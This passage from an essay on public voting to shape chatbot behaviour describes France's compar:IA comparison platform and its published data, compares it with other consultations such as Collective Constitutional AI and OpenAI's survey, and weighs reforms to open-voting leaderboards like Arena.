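The French government runs compar:IA as a free, non-commercial public service. The Ministry of Culture and the state's digital agency, DINUM, started it to make more French-language data available for training models while respecting copyright. French made up only 0.16% of the training text for Meta's Llama 2. The ministry also says the project aims to make conversational AI more transparent and accessible to everyone.

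The site opened in October 2024, using code adapted from Chatbot Arena. Visitors don't need an account. They tick a box agreeing to the reuse of their data, then type a request and compare answers from two unnamed models. They can react to individual messages and vote on the whole conversation. Afterwards the site names the models and estimates how much energy each one used.

By 7 February 2026, compar:IA had recorded more than 300,000 unique visitors and 600,000 prompts, and it offered 104 models, 29 of them proprietary. Termignon and colleagues also count more than 250,000 "preference votes", but they say elsewhere that this includes reactions to individual messages. Even with those reactions included, the average is less than one judgment per visitor.

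The government publishes the data in three sets, which held about 410,000 conversations, 149,000 votes and 92,800 reactions in June 2026, according to the French Ministry of Culture's *Jeux de données compar:IA*. An AI model checks conversations for personal information before publication, and the site withholds those it flags, about 5% of the total. Outsiders can use the data under an open licence, but they may not train models on answers from proprietary models or from some open-weight ones.

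PIX, a national website for learning digital skills, has added the platform to its AI course, and Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use it this way in 2026. Groups can also discuss the models' answers in a workshop, which more than 1,400 people have signed up as possible leaders for. Participants can hear other people's reasons in these discussions, but the ranking counts only votes and reactions.

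Public ownership doesn't make the voters representative. Termignon and colleagues say that users choose to take part, tend to be interested in AI or digital tools already, and often arrive through schools and other institutions. The site collects no information about users' age, occupation or education, so it can't give under-represented groups more weight. Not collecting it protects privacy and makes it easy to join in, but it also means the government can't say whose preferences it is publishing. Termignon and colleagues call the ranking indicative rather than definitive. Like Arena's ranking, it also tends to reward formatting.

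Another French consultation compared its participants' gender, age and region with national figures. *Dialogue national IA* (2025) reports that 33,922 people submitted 1,025 proposals on how AI could improve life in France and cast 102,236 votes. People in the greater Paris region cast 17% of the votes and make up 18% of the population, according to the results page, *Comment l'IA peut-elle améliorer la vie des Français en limitant les risques ?* A good match by region doesn't mean that participants were typical in their interest in AI, but readers can see some of the gaps. One proposal, for a government body that would test AI systems for risks and block dangerous ones, won 48% agreement and 23% disagreement. People couldn't express a view like that by choosing between two chatbot answers.

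The three projects that collected judgments about chatbots differ in what they asked and what happened next:

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey | compar:IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Sample matched to US adults, with a filter for familiarity with AI | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | Anyone who visits |
| Question | Should an AI behave this way? | Which of four answers do you prefer, and why? | Which of two answers do you prefer? |
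| Who chose the subjects | Participants and researchers | OpenAI | Participants |
| Effect on a model | Trained an experimental model | Led to changes in written rules | Developers may use the data |

The effect of compar:IA is the hardest to trace. By early 2026, 778 people had asked for access to its data on Hugging Face. Only 25 answered a survey about how they used the data, and about eight of them mentioned training models. A public body can collect votes openly, without selling evaluations to the companies it ranks, but this gives it no power over how those companies build their chatbots.

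### Is open voting better than the alternatives?

Defenders of open voting can reply that these standards are too demanding. No chatbot developer lets a representative public vote decide how its product behaves. Anthropic and OpenAI each consulted about 1,000 people, and company researchers played a large part in deciding how to use the answers. Arena has collected tens of millions of votes and continues to collect them as models change.

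Leaving the decision to the market wouldn't give everyone an equal say either. A business with a contract worth millions can influence a developer far more than someone using the free version of a chatbot. On Arena, a vote from a person with no money counts as much as an executive's. But neither the market nor Arena gives a say to people like the neighbours in the smoke alarm example, who live with the consequences of somebody else's choice.

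Open voting may also be better than no public channel at all. Without Arena, developers would rely more on their own staff, paid raters and private customer data, and the public would see less of the evidence. This is a good reason to keep open voting, but not to treat its results as the public's decision. The main danger is that a company could use popularity with volunteers as an excuse not to consult anyone else. There is little sign of this so far, since Anthropic and OpenAI both ran their consultations while the leaderboard was already operating.

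How much justification a developer needs also depends on what it uses the votes to decide. A developer that uses them to choose between two page layouts is doing ordinary product testing and doesn't need democratic approval. It needs a better justification to use them to decide when a chatbot should flatter people or help them do something risky.

### What reforms could change

Arena could fix several of its weaknesses while keeping open voting. It could recruit a panel that resembles the public, limit how many votes each member casts and publish the panel's ranking beside the volunteers'. It could also weight the panel's votes to correct for groups that are hard to recruit. These changes would bring it much closer to meeting the first two standards, though some people would still refuse to join.

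As a smaller step, Termignon and colleagues suggest letting compar:IA users volunteer how familiar they are with AI. That would allow a rough comparison between enthusiasts and newcomers, but people who choose to answer might differ from those who don't.

Arena could also make developers answer to voters. It could let developers test unreleased models only if they explain publicly what they learned and changed. An independent board could hear complaints about the scoring rules and review changes to those rules before they take effect. Developers might object to revealing their plans, and Arena has reason not to drive away paying customers, but neither reform requires a new kind of vote.

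Understanding and reasons are harder to add. Arena could explain more clearly how developers use the votes and ask people why they chose an answer. But each vote would still record what one person preferred for their own request, and voters who explained their choices still wouldn't hear other people's arguments. Counting the votes differently wouldn't help. Khalaf and colleagues' robust lottery, for instance, protects groups of voters whom the overall result serves badly, but it can't protect people who are affected by an answer and didn't vote.

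For those cases, developers need to ask a different question. They could show a recruited panel the smoke alarm request, let its members hear from a tenant and a fire officer, and ask what a chatbot should tell anyone who lives in a shared building. Open votes could still help developers decide how to word the answer.
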